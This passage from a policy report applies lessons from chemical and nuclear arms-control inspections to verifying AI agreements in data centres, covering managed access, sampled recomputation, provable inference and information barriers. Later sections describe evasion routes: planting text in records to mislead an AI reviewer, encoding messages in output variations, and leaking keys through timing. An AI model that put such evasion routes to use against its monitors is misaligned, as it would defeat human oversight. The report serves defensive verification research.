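Many of these methods come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It allows routine inspections of declared chemical plants, as well as challenge inspections, in which a member country can request an inspection of any site in another member country, declared or not, where it suspects a violation. During the negotiations, companies and governments worried that inspections would expose trade and military secrets. Greco (1991) explains in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that negotiators developed managed access partly to overcome resistance to mandatory challenge inspections.

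Governments tried out the methods before they finished the treaty. Hansard (1990), the record of the British parliament, describes a two-year programme of six practice challenge inspections at government sites. Britain favoured random selective access, in which inspectors choose a limited number of places at random to see. Greco reports that after four trials at military sites, Britain thought inspectors could work effectively without learning confidential information, even where it stored nuclear weapons.

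East Germany also held a trial inspection. Its *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990) proposed that inspectors start with the least intrusive checks and go further only if the results call for it. The United States tested this method twice.

The trial most relevant to an AI company took place at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana. The inspection team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know how the plant operated and was assigned to spy on it. He looked around and went through the plant's records and, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), written for the US Congress, worked out enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money. This may be a worst case, because he had two and a half days, no ordinary inspection duties and looser supervision than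 his colleagues, but any inspector also has to look around and read records.

The Office of Technology Assessment lists ways an inspection can reveal a chemical plant's confidential information. Labels on containers can identify suppliers, instrument panels may show the exact temperature and pressure of a process, and a trained engineer can combine a piping diagram with what is visible to deduce how materials flow. A study for the American chemical industry found that an engineer could also reconstruct a company's technology from its reports to regulators, by combining pieces of data that did not deserve protection individually.

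Most of the remedies were simple. A company could choose the inspectors' route, train senior managers as escorts, turn off computers and keep records on treaty-related chemicals separate from other records. A piece of tape over a gauge might sometimes be enough, instead of an expensive shroud. In another American trial, the host kept sensitive drawings in a locked container on site, where inspectors could consult them on later visits. The inspectors took away some sketches and calculations for their report, but no confidential drawings or operating procedures.

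At a workshop recorded by Tucker (2002) in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, John Walker of the British Foreign Office summarised the lessons of Britain's trials. Hosts could allow some form of access to every building, however sensitive. They did better to look up an answer than to give an incomplete or wrong one, and meetings twice a day helped to settle problems. But when hosts seemed too helpful, the inspectors suspected they were being led, which complicates the conclusion from the 2010 nuclear exercise about proactive hosts. Some form of access is also not always enough, because the Norwegians had it in 2010 and still could not find the diversion routes.

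By 2002, at least eight countries, including Brazil, India, Pakistan and South Africa, had held trial challenge inspections, and some had invited representatives of the convention's inspectorate. The teams had only about ten people each, and Tucker warns that a large site might need far more. No country had yet requested a real challenge inspection, so no one had experience of carrying one out with an unwilling host.

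Real routine inspections had begun by then, and the early results were good. *Arms Control*, a report by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, covers the first seven American companies inspected under the convention. They were generally able to protect their proprietary information, and the visits cost them between $6,000 and $107,000 each. GAO cautioned against drawing conclusions from so few companies. The Office of Technology Assessment had already argued in 1993 that inspections would add only slightly to the risk of industrial espionage, since bribing an employee would almost certainly be easier than infiltrating an inspection team.

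### From the gate to the rack row

An inspection of a data centre would start with paperwork. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out the steps for checking that exported American chips are where they should be, and much of the procedure would also suit a treaty inspection. Before the visit, the company sends a list of chips with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will meet the inspectors. A host that considers the full rack map too sensitive could keep it in a locked container at the inspector station, as in the American chemical trial.

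At the gate, the company has to protect its guard routines, camera positions and detailed site plan. The 2009 controls (identity checks, surrendered devices and numbered notepads) would work here with little change. Without their own cameras and phones, though, the inspectors lose an independent record of what they saw. If the site's address is already public, the host has less reason to ban GPS than a weapons plant would, so it could permit one reading at the gate.

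Inspectors and their hosts should check each other's identities. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used replica servers, with labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that was already gone, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors should check the people who greet them against credentials sent in advance.

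The company will also care where inspectors have worked and where they will work next, because the people who best understand a cluster could also make the most use of its secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same difficulty. Its member countries can reject individual inspectors, and its staff must sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. Some analysts wanted to bar former inspectors from private industry for five years, or to avoid recruiting from industry altogether. Every such rule makes it harder to find inspectors with the expertise to notice something unusual in a server rack.

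The cooling and electrical equipment outside the buildings gives a rough idea of how much computing the site can support. The equipment's design may be valuable to competitors, and knowing its weak points could help a saboteur. The host could keep inspectors on a marked route and cover the rating plates. Inspectors could then count the machines but would know less about their capacity, and might miss a moderate amount of undeclared computing. Covering the machines completely would achieve little, since Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point out that commercial satellites could identify specialised cooling units from above.

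Baker and colleagues suggest checking for hidden rooms. Inspectors can start during the walk around the outside by noting the length of the outer walls, which they can then compare with the rooms they see later. They need a floor plan for this, even if it shows only walls, doors and the purpose of each room. The 2010 inspectors had no such plan, and could not make up for it by walking around inside.

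Screens in the control room may show the names of jobs and customers, faults, and how busy each part of the cluster is. Operators probably can't switch them all off during a visit. A simpler option is to keep inspectors out of the room and have a member of staff show them only the agreed information on a separate screen. But the host would then decide what appears on that screen, so inspectors would lose the chance to notice something unexpected. They could recover part of that chance by choosing, at random and on the spot, which racks and hours the screen should show.

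The way switches and cables connect thousands of accelerators is sensitive because it affects how well the accelerators work together on one job. Covering the switch fronts and cable trays would hide these connections, but an inspector then couldn't see whether a cable leads to an undeclared cluster, and couldn't seal a cover that technicians need to open. Torland's shrouded tools posed the same problem. One compromise would be to hide the connections inside the room but leave uncovered every point where a cable enters or leaves it.

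Older treaties also offer a rule for deciding which covers are acceptable. Greco explains that under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, a host could refuse to open a container if any of its dimensions was less than two metres. The treaty dealt with large weapons, so a small box was unlikely to contain one. A small cover could hide a single accelerator but not a large cluster, so a limit slightly smaller than a rack would suit an agreement about large clusters better than one that tracks every chip.

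The number of racks in the data hall shows the size of the cluster, and their arrangement may reveal how the company builds its clusters. The host could keep inspectors on a walkway and let them look down each row from the end. They could count the racks from there, but at a site like Meta's they might not be able to tell the accelerators from the cooling equipment.

Inspectors would also be short of time. Checking all of Meta's roughly 2,300 accelerator racks within the 75-minute limit of the 2010 exercise would leave about two seconds for each. A random sample is more practical. If a fraction *f* of the racks is fake and the inspectors check *n* of them, their chance of checking at least one fake is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 5% are fake, checking 59 racks gives a 95% chance. That leaves 76 seconds per rack, enough to read a label but perhaps not to examine the hardware properly. The calculation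 assumes that the inspectors choose from a complete list and recognise a fake when they see one.

At the rack, the company may want to hide custom hardware, cabling and any labels that identify a customer or project. A technician could open the rack the inspectors choose and cover everything except the serial numbers. Host staff could take the photographs and hold them for review, as they did with measurement data in 2009. But a serial number alone is weak evidence if someone can print a fake sticker. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check labels for tampering and physically probe the equipment to make sure it works. A strict host would probably forbid inspectors from touching the equipment, and switching off a rack could interrupt a job running across thousands of chips. The technician could instead carry out the test while the inspectors watch, which would be safer for the host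 but less convincing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that international inspectors install their own cameras in data centres, aimed at the chips, to detect anyone removing, adding or modifying them. The cameras in the 2009 exercise were notional and covered places the host did not consider sensitive, such as ceilings and unused exits. A camera aimed at the racks would be more useful, but it would also record technicians and open equipment for as long as it was installed, so the parties would have to agree on its field of view as carefully as on a visitor's route.

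A company that refuses all visitors could offer a video tour, with an employee carrying the camera and the inspector giving directions. The inspector might ask to see a particular rack without warning, or have the employee hold up a code to show that the picture is live. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as less effective than a visit, because a host could stage the scene or use AI to generate the video.

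A chemical company can ask inspectors to analyse samples on site and test only for the substances that the treaty controls. Inspectors can't run an equivalent test on the work that chips are doing just by looking at a rack. Wasil and colleagues propose that chips keep activity logs, and that inspectors get enough access to confirm that no unauthorised training is taking place, but not enough to see the exact tasks. Escorts and shrouds can't limit access in this way, because the same data contains both the evidence and the secret.

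## Information barriers: measuring a secret and reporting only yes or no

Inspectors sometimes have a question they can answer only from secret evidence, such as whether a sealed container still holds the core of a warhead. An information barrier lets a machine examine the evidence in their place.

### From gamma rays to a green light

The device that Britain and Norway tested in June 2009 had two parts, a germanium detector and a box of electronics. Different kinds of radioactive atoms emit gamma rays at different energies. Cobalt-60, the stand-in for plutonium, emits mainly at 1,173 and 1,332 kiloelectronvolts (keV). A gamma ray that hits the germanium crystal causes an electrical pulse whose size depends on the ray's energy. The electronics sorted the pulses by size to produce a spectrum, a graph with a peak at each energy where many rays arrived.

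Software then compared the spectrum with the declared material. A green light meant that the container held the material, and a red light meant that it held none or too little, without showing which. According to Norway and the United Kingdom, the box deleted all its data as soon as it had shown the result. This protected the host, but nobody could re-examine a disputed result, so the teams could only measure again.

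According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (2009), the engineers chose a high-resolution detector because it makes a correct answer more likely and the device harder to fool. They kept the rest of the device as simple as possible, partly because they expected trouble convincing non-technical decision-makers that a complex device was genuine.

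### Measuring plutonium

The next version had to recognise the kind of plutonium used in weapons, which is mostly plutonium-239 with only a little plutonium-240. The exact proportions in a country's warheads may be secret, so the partners programmed the device to report only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold.

A ratio is easier to measure through a closed container than a mass. The number of gamma rays counted in one peak is roughly

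*C* = *N* × *r* × *e*

where *N* is the number of atoms, *r* is the rate at which each atom emits rays of that energy, and *e* is the fraction of rays that the detector registers. Inspectors don't know *e*, because it depends on the shape of the plutonium and the thickness of the container. But plutonium-240 has a peak near 642 keV and plutonium-239 has one near 646 keV, and at such similar energies *e* is almost the same for both. Dividing one count by the other cancels it out:

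*N*239 / *N*240 ≈ (*C*239 / *C*240) × (*r*240 / *r*239)

Physicists know the emission rates, so software can calculate the ratio without measuring how much plutonium is present. The software has to subtract the background radiation and separate the two peaks, which is difficult because they are less than 1% apart and partly overlap.

In autumn 2012 the partners took the device to Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and measured plutonium samples of hundreds of grams each, with a range of isotope ratios. Inspectors from Euratom, which safeguards civilian nuclear material in Europe, were present. The partners then improved the accuracy of the analysis and in 2014 tested it on internationally recognised reference samples. By 2015 the device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. Norway and the United Kingdom used these measurements to evaluate how often it would show a wrong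 green or red light, but their account of the tests does not give the error rates. They describe the device as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

A wrong green light could let a host substitute other material, while a wrong red light makes an honest host look like a cheat. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a genuine item fails 1% of the time. If inspectors check 100 genuine items, the chance of at least one wrong red light is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). An agreement therefore needs rules for repeating a measurement before anyone alleges cheating.

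Norwegian researchers later re-examined the device's algorithm. *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) used gamma-ray data collected during the device's development. It found a few discrepancies in how the algorithm fitted peaks, concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and studied how other radioactive sources could spoil the result. *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) applied the algorithm to spent reactor fuel, which contains many other radioactive substances. The results agreed well with those of an established analysis program, apart from some discrepancies that the paper attributed partly to those substances.

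An information barrier makes such faults harder to notice. A physicist in an ordinary laboratory might see a strange peak in the spectrum and become suspicious, but with a barrier nobody sees the spectrum. In the 2010 exercise, the Norwegian inspectors asked whether the host could trick the detector.

### Checking a property or matching a reference

The British and Norwegian device performs an attribute check, which tests whether an item has a particular property. The 2009 presentation lists four possible properties: the presence of fissile material, its isotope ratio, its mass and its age. The host would usually declare a lower limit, such as a minimum mass, because an exact figure could reveal too much.

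The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on attribute checks under the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002, so that the IAEA could verify plutonium from weapons while its shape and composition stayed secret. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* describes their system, AVNG, which combined a gamma-ray detector with a neutron counter. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons at once. Software can estimate the mass of plutonium from the count of neutrons that arrive together and the isotope ratio from the gamma rays.

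The detectors and the threshold test sat inside the barrier, and the operator could reach only the display, the controls and the power supply. Everything that crossed the boundary had to pass through a filter that blocked classified information. But equipment that always stays closed is hard to check for tampering. *Information Barriers* (MacArthur, 2000) describes a mode in which people could open the equipment while a circuit made sure that it held no classified data. People from the two countries and the IAEA watched a demonstration of such equipment in June 1999. A related system in MacArthur et al. (2001) also tested whether the plutonium was in metallic form. The Trilateral Initiative ended before the IAEA could use any of this equipment in real inspections.

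A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass all these attribute checks without ever having been in a warhead. A template check is more specific because it compares the item with the recorded radiation of a reference item. But the equipment has to store that secret recording between inspections, and the check is only useful if the reference item is genuine.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording the secret pattern. A machine fires neutrons through the item at an array of detectors. Normally the counts would form a picture of the inside, like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with a starting count, equal to an agreed total minus the number that a genuine item should add. If the agreed total is 5,000 and the host expects 1,800 neutrons at one spot, it loads 3,200. A genuine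 item brings every detector to about 5,000, so the inspectors see a blank picture. A different item leaves some counts too high or too low.

A dishonest host could choose starting counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use with the reference item and which with the item under test. A host that has matched one set to a fake has a one in two chance of avoiding detection, because the inspectors might use that set with the fake. After ten rounds with fresh detectors, the chance is 1 in 1,024. An experiment published in 2016 showed that the method could compare non-nuclear objects. The method protects the host's secrets least when something goes wrong by accident, because a genuine warhead slightly out of place would spoil the blank picture and might reveal part of its design.

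### Re-running a sample of the work

The counterpart in a data centre is sampled recomputation, in which a sealed computer cluster re-runs a random selection of the host's workloads. Cankaya gives the fullest description in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

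In Cankaya's design, inspectors install taps on the front-end network links of a group of accelerators. The taps hash each customer's question and the model's answer and send the hashes to both sides, so the host can't later alter the question or answer without detection. The host keeps the original data and a record of how it says the chips processed the question.

Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The host must then put the matching data into a sealed cluster inside its own building. The cluster checks the data against the hashes, runs the declared model on the same question and compares the answers. In the simplest version, only "match" or "mismatch" leaves the cluster. Cankaya would use at least three separate computing systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and release a result only when they agree. It is still unclear how far either side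 can trust the equipment.

The sealed cluster can also repeat a disputed check, because the host keeps the data. The nuclear measuring device deleted its spectrum, so repeating a check required a new measurement.

Re-running a workload is like a template check, except that the cluster makes a fresh reference each time. It shows that the record is accurate, but the recorded workload might still be one that the agreement forbids. The cluster therefore also needs attribute checks, such as whether the model is on an approved list. Rules about how customers use the model require more judgement. Cankaya suggests having an AI program read the records, and mentions one proposal in which the program can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". But a host could plant text in the records to mislead the program.

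Even an honest re-run may not match exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. An accelerator adds a huge quantity of numbers, in an order that can change with how many requests it is handling at once. A tiny difference in rounding can make the model output a different word, which may change the rest of the answer.

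Cankaya's solution is to record everything that affects the rounding: the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work is divided among chips, and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding this way for Qwen3 4B, a small open model. Another method, DiFR, tolerates small differences and tests statistically whether the declared model could have produced the answer. DiFR would probably be easier for companies to adopt, but a dishonest host could try to exploit the tolerance, for example by encoding a message in small variations of the output.

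Training is harder to check than inference because the chips exchange far more data, mostly over the back-end network. Inspectors would therefore have to treat the whole training cluster as one unit or tap much faster links. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against concentrating most of the field's effort on inference. Checks on inference could support a complete pause in training, but an agreement that allowed limited training would need a way to check the training itself.

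### What exists so far

Cankaya published the system overview as a draft to attract corrections. The overview describes its analysis of possible attacks as underdeveloped and leaves open basic questions, such as how to securely install and power the sealed cluster's equipment. Most of the parts exist commercially or as prototypes, but the complete system has not been built.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, has started building a physical version. Its pilot combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after an appeal by AI company employees on 28 July 2026, describes the system as unfinished. It also describes a testbed that Lucid Computing, a startup, runs on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results,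 including failures.

One rack is a sensible size for a pilot because engineers can test whether honest workloads pass before they try to catch dishonest ones. But a site like Meta's has thousands of racks and much more varied traffic. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged in a summary dated 1 December 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, that the technical tools for verification were still not ready to deploy.

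### Replacing the sealed cluster with a proof

Inspectors can use cryptography to check a workload without the data going to any machine they control. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that makes zero-knowledge proofs. The host first commits to a model's weights by publishing a kind of fingerprint of them. For each answer the model gives, the host can then produce a file proving that the answer came from the committed model, without revealing the weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify agreements on the pace of AI development.

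The main drawback is the computing required. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) but uses only about 17 billion for each token, or piece of text. One H100 accelerator could prove about 110 tokens per second.

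Proving an answer takes 72 times as much computation as producing it, so a company that needs 1,000 accelerators to serve its customers would need another 72,000 to prove every answer. Proving only a sample takes far less. If inspectors requested proofs for 300 answers of 1,024 tokens each, one H100 working at 110 tokens per second would produce them in about 47 minutes. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but only once per model for roughly 16 million requests. The proofs would total about 5.6 gigabytes. An ordinary processor with 24 threads would take 17 seconds to check each proof, or 85 minutes to check them all one after another.

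The technology has improved quickly. Cankaya cites zkLLM, an earlier system that took 803 seconds on an A100 accelerator to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or about 2.6 tokens per second. FlashProve is around 40 times faster, although part of the gain comes from a newer chip.

FlashProve is meant for customers who already know the question and the answer. Inspectors should see neither, so the proof would have to hide them as well. According to Cankaya, many systems of this type also require the model's architecture to be public, but some companies keep that secret. The proofs work with whole numbers, so they don't naturally reproduce the rounding that happens on accelerators. A sealed cluster avoids these problems but needs much more physical protection.

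### What 300 checks would catch

The formula for sampling racks works for records too. If 1% of the host's records are false and the inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The total number of records hardly affects this result, so 300 checks are about as good for a billion records as for a million. The share of false records matters much more. If only 0.01% are false, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance.

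Whether a 1% violation is serious depends on the agreement and the size of the site. At Meta's site, 1% of the computing equals 830 accelerators working full time. In the earlier example of a 90-day job on 80,000 accelerators, 1% would be about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. That amount might be acceptable under a rule about very large training runs but not under a ban on certain uses of AI.

Records also vary greatly in size. One may cover a short answer and another a week of training, so an inspector who gives each record the same chance of selection will probably miss the training. A better method would be to make the chance proportional to computing time, so that records that cover 1% of the computing time have a 1% chance of selection at each draw.

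The calculation also assumes that a false record always fails the re-run, that the host commits to its records before the inspectors choose which to check, and that the records cover all the work done, since sampling can't find unrecorded workloads.

A 95% chance of detection may be enough to deter a host that wants to stay in the agreement. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Repeated inspections strengthen the deterrent. If the violation continues and the inspectors check another 300 records the next month, the chance of missing it both times falls to about 0.24%.

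The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If honest records fail to match once in 1,000 checks, perhaps because of hardware faults, the chance of at least one mismatch in 300 checks is 26%. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, but accepting every technical excuse would remove the deterrent. A pilot should therefore measure the error rate on honest workloads, including at busy times and after software updates, before anyone decides how to interpret a mismatch.

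### What 300 answers could give away

Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so 300 answers carry at most 300 bits. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Even if every answer revealed a different bit of the weights, inspectors would need about 27 billion inspections of 300 answers each to copy the model.

The answers would usually carry far less than 300 bits, because everyone expects an honest host's records to match. If 999 in 1,000 match and the failures are random, 300 answers contain about 3.4 bits of information on average. The host could reveal even less by releasing a single verdict for the whole batch, but if the batch failed, the inspectors would not know which record to investigate.

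The 300-bit limit applies only to the official output. If a dishonest device could choose among 1,000 different moments to release each answer, the timing could carry almost 10 more bits per answer, or about 3,000 bits in all. Radio signals or changes in power use could carry more. A device might also signal a bit by failing on purpose. In Cankaya's design, the host's equipment receives each result and forwards it in a batch or at a random time. The design also sets an agreed limit on failures. The inspectors get a copy of what the host forwards, so they can check that the host has not changed the result.

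A small leak can also do serious harm. A common type of encryption key is 256 bits long, so it would fit into 300 yes-or-no answers. If a spy had already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights, a rigged device with access to the key could leak it through the answers. The host should keep such keys out of the sealed cluster.

Even equipment that works as intended can reveal a secret if inspectors are free to choose the questions. Suppose a nuclear barrier let them change the mass threshold after each answer. If they knew the mass was between 0 and 8 kilograms, they could ask whether it was above 4 kilograms, then above 2 or 6 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. After ten answers, the range would be about 8 grams wide. In the same way, 20 yes-or-no answers could pick out one training recipe from a list of a million. A rival might need only one answer to learn whether a company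 used a particular technique.

Inspectors using the British and Norwegian device could ask only the question built into its software. Cankaya wants the sealed cluster to be programmable, so that inspectors can later search old records with better methods. This would make evasion harder, but each new program would let inspectors ask another question about the host's secrets. A short list of fixed questions would be safer for a first trial. Both sides would approve any additions, and the host would keep a running count of all the answers it has given.

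## Trusting the equipment: the conflict between host and inspector

A green light from a measuring device helps an inspection only if both sides trust the device. In certification, the host checks that the device reveals nothing except the light, and in authentication, the inspectors check that the light depends on what is in the container.

NNSA defines certification as covering safety as well as secrecy. It defines authentication as confidence that the readings reflect the true state of the item and that nobody has altered or replaced the equipment at any time, so examining a device the week before the inspection is not enough.

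In their 2011 exercise at Burghfield, Britain and the United States tried to let both the host and the inspectors check the equipment, and NNSA lists the conflict between the two checks among the exercise's results. If the inspectors examine a detector and then hand it to the host, the host could alter it while looking inside for hidden transmitters, so the inspectors can no longer be sure that it is the detector they examined. If the host checks it first, the host has the same doubt about the inspectors.

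The conflict continues after the measurement, when the device may contain secret data. The host won't want it to leave the building, but the inspectors may want to take it apart to check whether it worked properly. The host usually has the stronger position. As the physicist Alexander Glaser put it in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), if you own the weapon, build the machine and control its surroundings, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

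A device can also give a wrong result without anyone tampering with it. TRADS, an American system, estimates the minimum mass of plutonium in a container. The 2011 exercise showed that its estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the object, and in 2013 the two countries measured the same mock-up again to study the problem. Inspectors therefore have to authenticate the measurement method as well as the device.

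### Building the device together

Both nuclear partnerships came to favour joint design as the remedy. If the two sides design and build a device together, neither has to approve a machine the other built alone, and they can plan for both kinds of check from the start. At a workshop on authentication in 2009, American and British specialists found several techniques less usable than they had expected. At a second workshop in 2014, they reviewed what had gone wrong since the first and discussed joint development at length.

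By then the two countries had a test case, a portal monitor they had begun designing in 2013. A portal monitor is a radiation detector that checks whatever passes through a doorway. This one had to detect small quantities of fissile material, meet a weapons plant's safety and security rules, and allow authentication. In 2015 they still had to build it and demonstrate it in a nuclear weapons facility.

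Britain and Norway had started earlier, with their gamma-ray device. They built its electronics in separate modules, using standard commercial components. Inspectors can buy the same components elsewhere for comparison, which they can't do with a secret custom chip. The modules also allow parts to be swapped. The two sides could build several copies of each circuit board, and the inspectors could pick some at random to take apart and leave the rest for use in the device.

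The partners also wrote the device's software twice to learn which version was easier to authenticate. One version is in Ada, a programming language that people can read fairly easily. A compiler translates Ada into the binary code that the processor runs, so an inspector who trusts the Ada text must also trust the compiler. The other version is in assembly code, which corresponds almost line by line to the binary. This leaves less room to hide something in the translation, but the text is longer and harder to follow. Norway and the United Kingdom did not say in their 2015 account which version was easier to authenticate. An inspection could also use both. Since they do the same mathematics, different results from the same measurement would reveal a fault in at least one of them.

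Even after the host and inspectors agree on a device's design, the inspectors still need to know that the copy in front of them matches it. Norway and the United Kingdom found that authenticating equipment and then guarding it is complicated and slow. They also concluded that the parties can't list the risks to a device until they know how they will use it in the inspection. A detector that sits in a locked host storeroom overnight needs different protection from one that the inspectors bring each morning.

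### The seals of December 2010

The teams in the 2010 exercise agreed on a simpler remedy, random selection, for a simpler piece of equipment, the seals on the weapon container. The British team playing Torland had insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment, so that the inspectors could not take covert measurements. This upset the Norwegian inspectors' plan to try out seals, because they had no reason to trust ones that came from the host.

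According to Norway and the United Kingdom, Torland presented seals of a type both sides had agreed on, and the inspectors drew two sets at random. They took one set off the site for destructive testing. The hosts carried the other set in a clear plastic bag while the inspectors kept it in sight. Inside the building, the hosts put these seals on the container and photographed them, and an inspector then checked them by hand.

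The method works because the host doesn't know which seals will go to the laboratory. Suppose the host offers 20 seals and has altered one of them. If the inspectors test five and use another five, the altered seal has a 25% chance of going to the laboratory, where it would be detected, and a 25% chance of going on the container. If they test ten and use five, the chance of detection doubles to 50%. This assumes that the laboratory can recognise an altered seal.

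The selection went well and gave both sides some confidence in the seals. The trial failed on the way to the container, when both sides lost sight of the bag at times. A dishonest host could have used such a moment to swap the seals, and the laboratory's results would then have applied to seals that nobody was using. The escorts found the sealing hard to manage even with extra staff inside the building, and participants called the procedure awkward. The teams also ran out of time to discuss the seal reader, the instrument for checking seals, and even a genuine seal is little use if the reader has been tampered with.

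The partners concluded that managed access has to cover equipment as well as people, at every stage from delivery to removal. The fault they found is fairly easy to correct because it involved a short trip with a plastic bag. Managed access is much harder to apply to electronics, where an alteration may be too small for a laboratory to find.

### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser (2019) argue in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that complex electronics are the reason no information barrier had satisfied both the host and the inspector after almost 30 years of research. Most designers had recommended simplicity but still built complicated systems, including an American one that ran Windows XP.

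Kütt and Glaser's prototype uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust the 6502. It has too little computing power to hide an elaborate cheating program, and its designers could hardly have planted a trapdoor for a measuring device that nobody had thought of.

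The prototype compares an item with a recorded reference. It counts 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them into 12 ranges of energy, and calculates

χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

where *M* is the count from the item in one range, *T* is the count from the reference, and Σ means adding up the results for all 12 ranges. If the reference has 10,000 counts in a range and the item has 10,500, that range adds 500² / 10,000 = 25. Chance alone would usually add only 1 or 2. The item passes if the total stays below a limit that the two sides have agreed on.

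In tests, the Apple recorded practically the same spectrum as a modern detector system and could detect subtle differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes. The comparison showed that the old processor is fast enough. It used small laboratory sources of sodium-22 and caesium-137, so it did not establish how the device would perform on a warhead.

The processor is also only one part of the device. Kütt and Glaser designed two new circuit boards for it, with a commercial high-voltage supply and a chip that turns the detector's pulses into numbers. They published the designs, but inspectors would have to authenticate these parts too. A dishonest host could also put a modern chip inside an old-looking case. Random selection would help, because inspectors could examine the selected chips under an ordinary microscope. The 6502's smallest features, about 8 thousandths of a millimetre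 wide, are large enough to see this way.

### Why accelerators defeat these methods

An old processor like the Apple's would be too slow to monitor a data centre's network traffic. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a monitoring device on a single 100-gigabit link has to handle millions of packets per second. The Apple's processor runs at one million cycles per second, so it would have less than one cycle for each packet.

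Inspectors also can't examine a modern accelerator as they would a 6502 processor. Harack and colleagues explain that an accelerator has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and that the only known way to map them all is to photograph each layer and then strip it off, which destroys the chip. Inspectors can't destroy some chips and use the results to check the rest, because nobody knows how to prove that two chips are identical.

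Random selection therefore gives much weaker assurance here, and how much it gives depends on how many chips a cheat needs to alter. If 1% of the accelerators at Meta's site were altered, a random 300 chosen for destruction would very probably include an altered one, but the chance would be about 0.4% if only one were altered. One altered chip might be enough, for example if it sat among chips that share unencrypted data and could pass that data on.

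Even a laboratory that took a chip apart could miss the alteration. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip without adding parts or changing its layout. They changed its dopants, the traces of other elements that control how transistors behave. Inspectors could try to watch the chips being made, but chip designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC guard their methods closely, and their governments would probably object too.

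A more practical idea is to leave the accelerators alone and build separate single-purpose devices, such as one that hashes the traffic on a cable. Harack and colleagues think these might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. The devices could use older manufacturing methods, and laboratories can reliably photograph the circuits of simple, single-layer chips. The two sides could also supervise production together. But a device on a fast optical cable needs a sophisticated processor just to turn light into bits, and Cankaya notes that securing the supply of such processors takes years even when only one country has to trust them.

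### Doing without a shared chip

Cankaya concludes that AI researchers should largely stop looking for a processor that two rival states can both trust, because three decades of work on mutually trusted electronics in the nuclear field produced only extremely simple chips. Instead, each side should use machines it trusts itself, and the system should compare their results.

The parts that both sides have to trust would contain no electronics. One is an optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that light from one enters both. If the inspectors' device sends out a hash, a splitter gives the host a copy of the signal, so the host can check that it contains the right hash. If the parties doubt a splitter, they can replace it and take it to a laboratory, much as the inspectors did with the seals in 2010.

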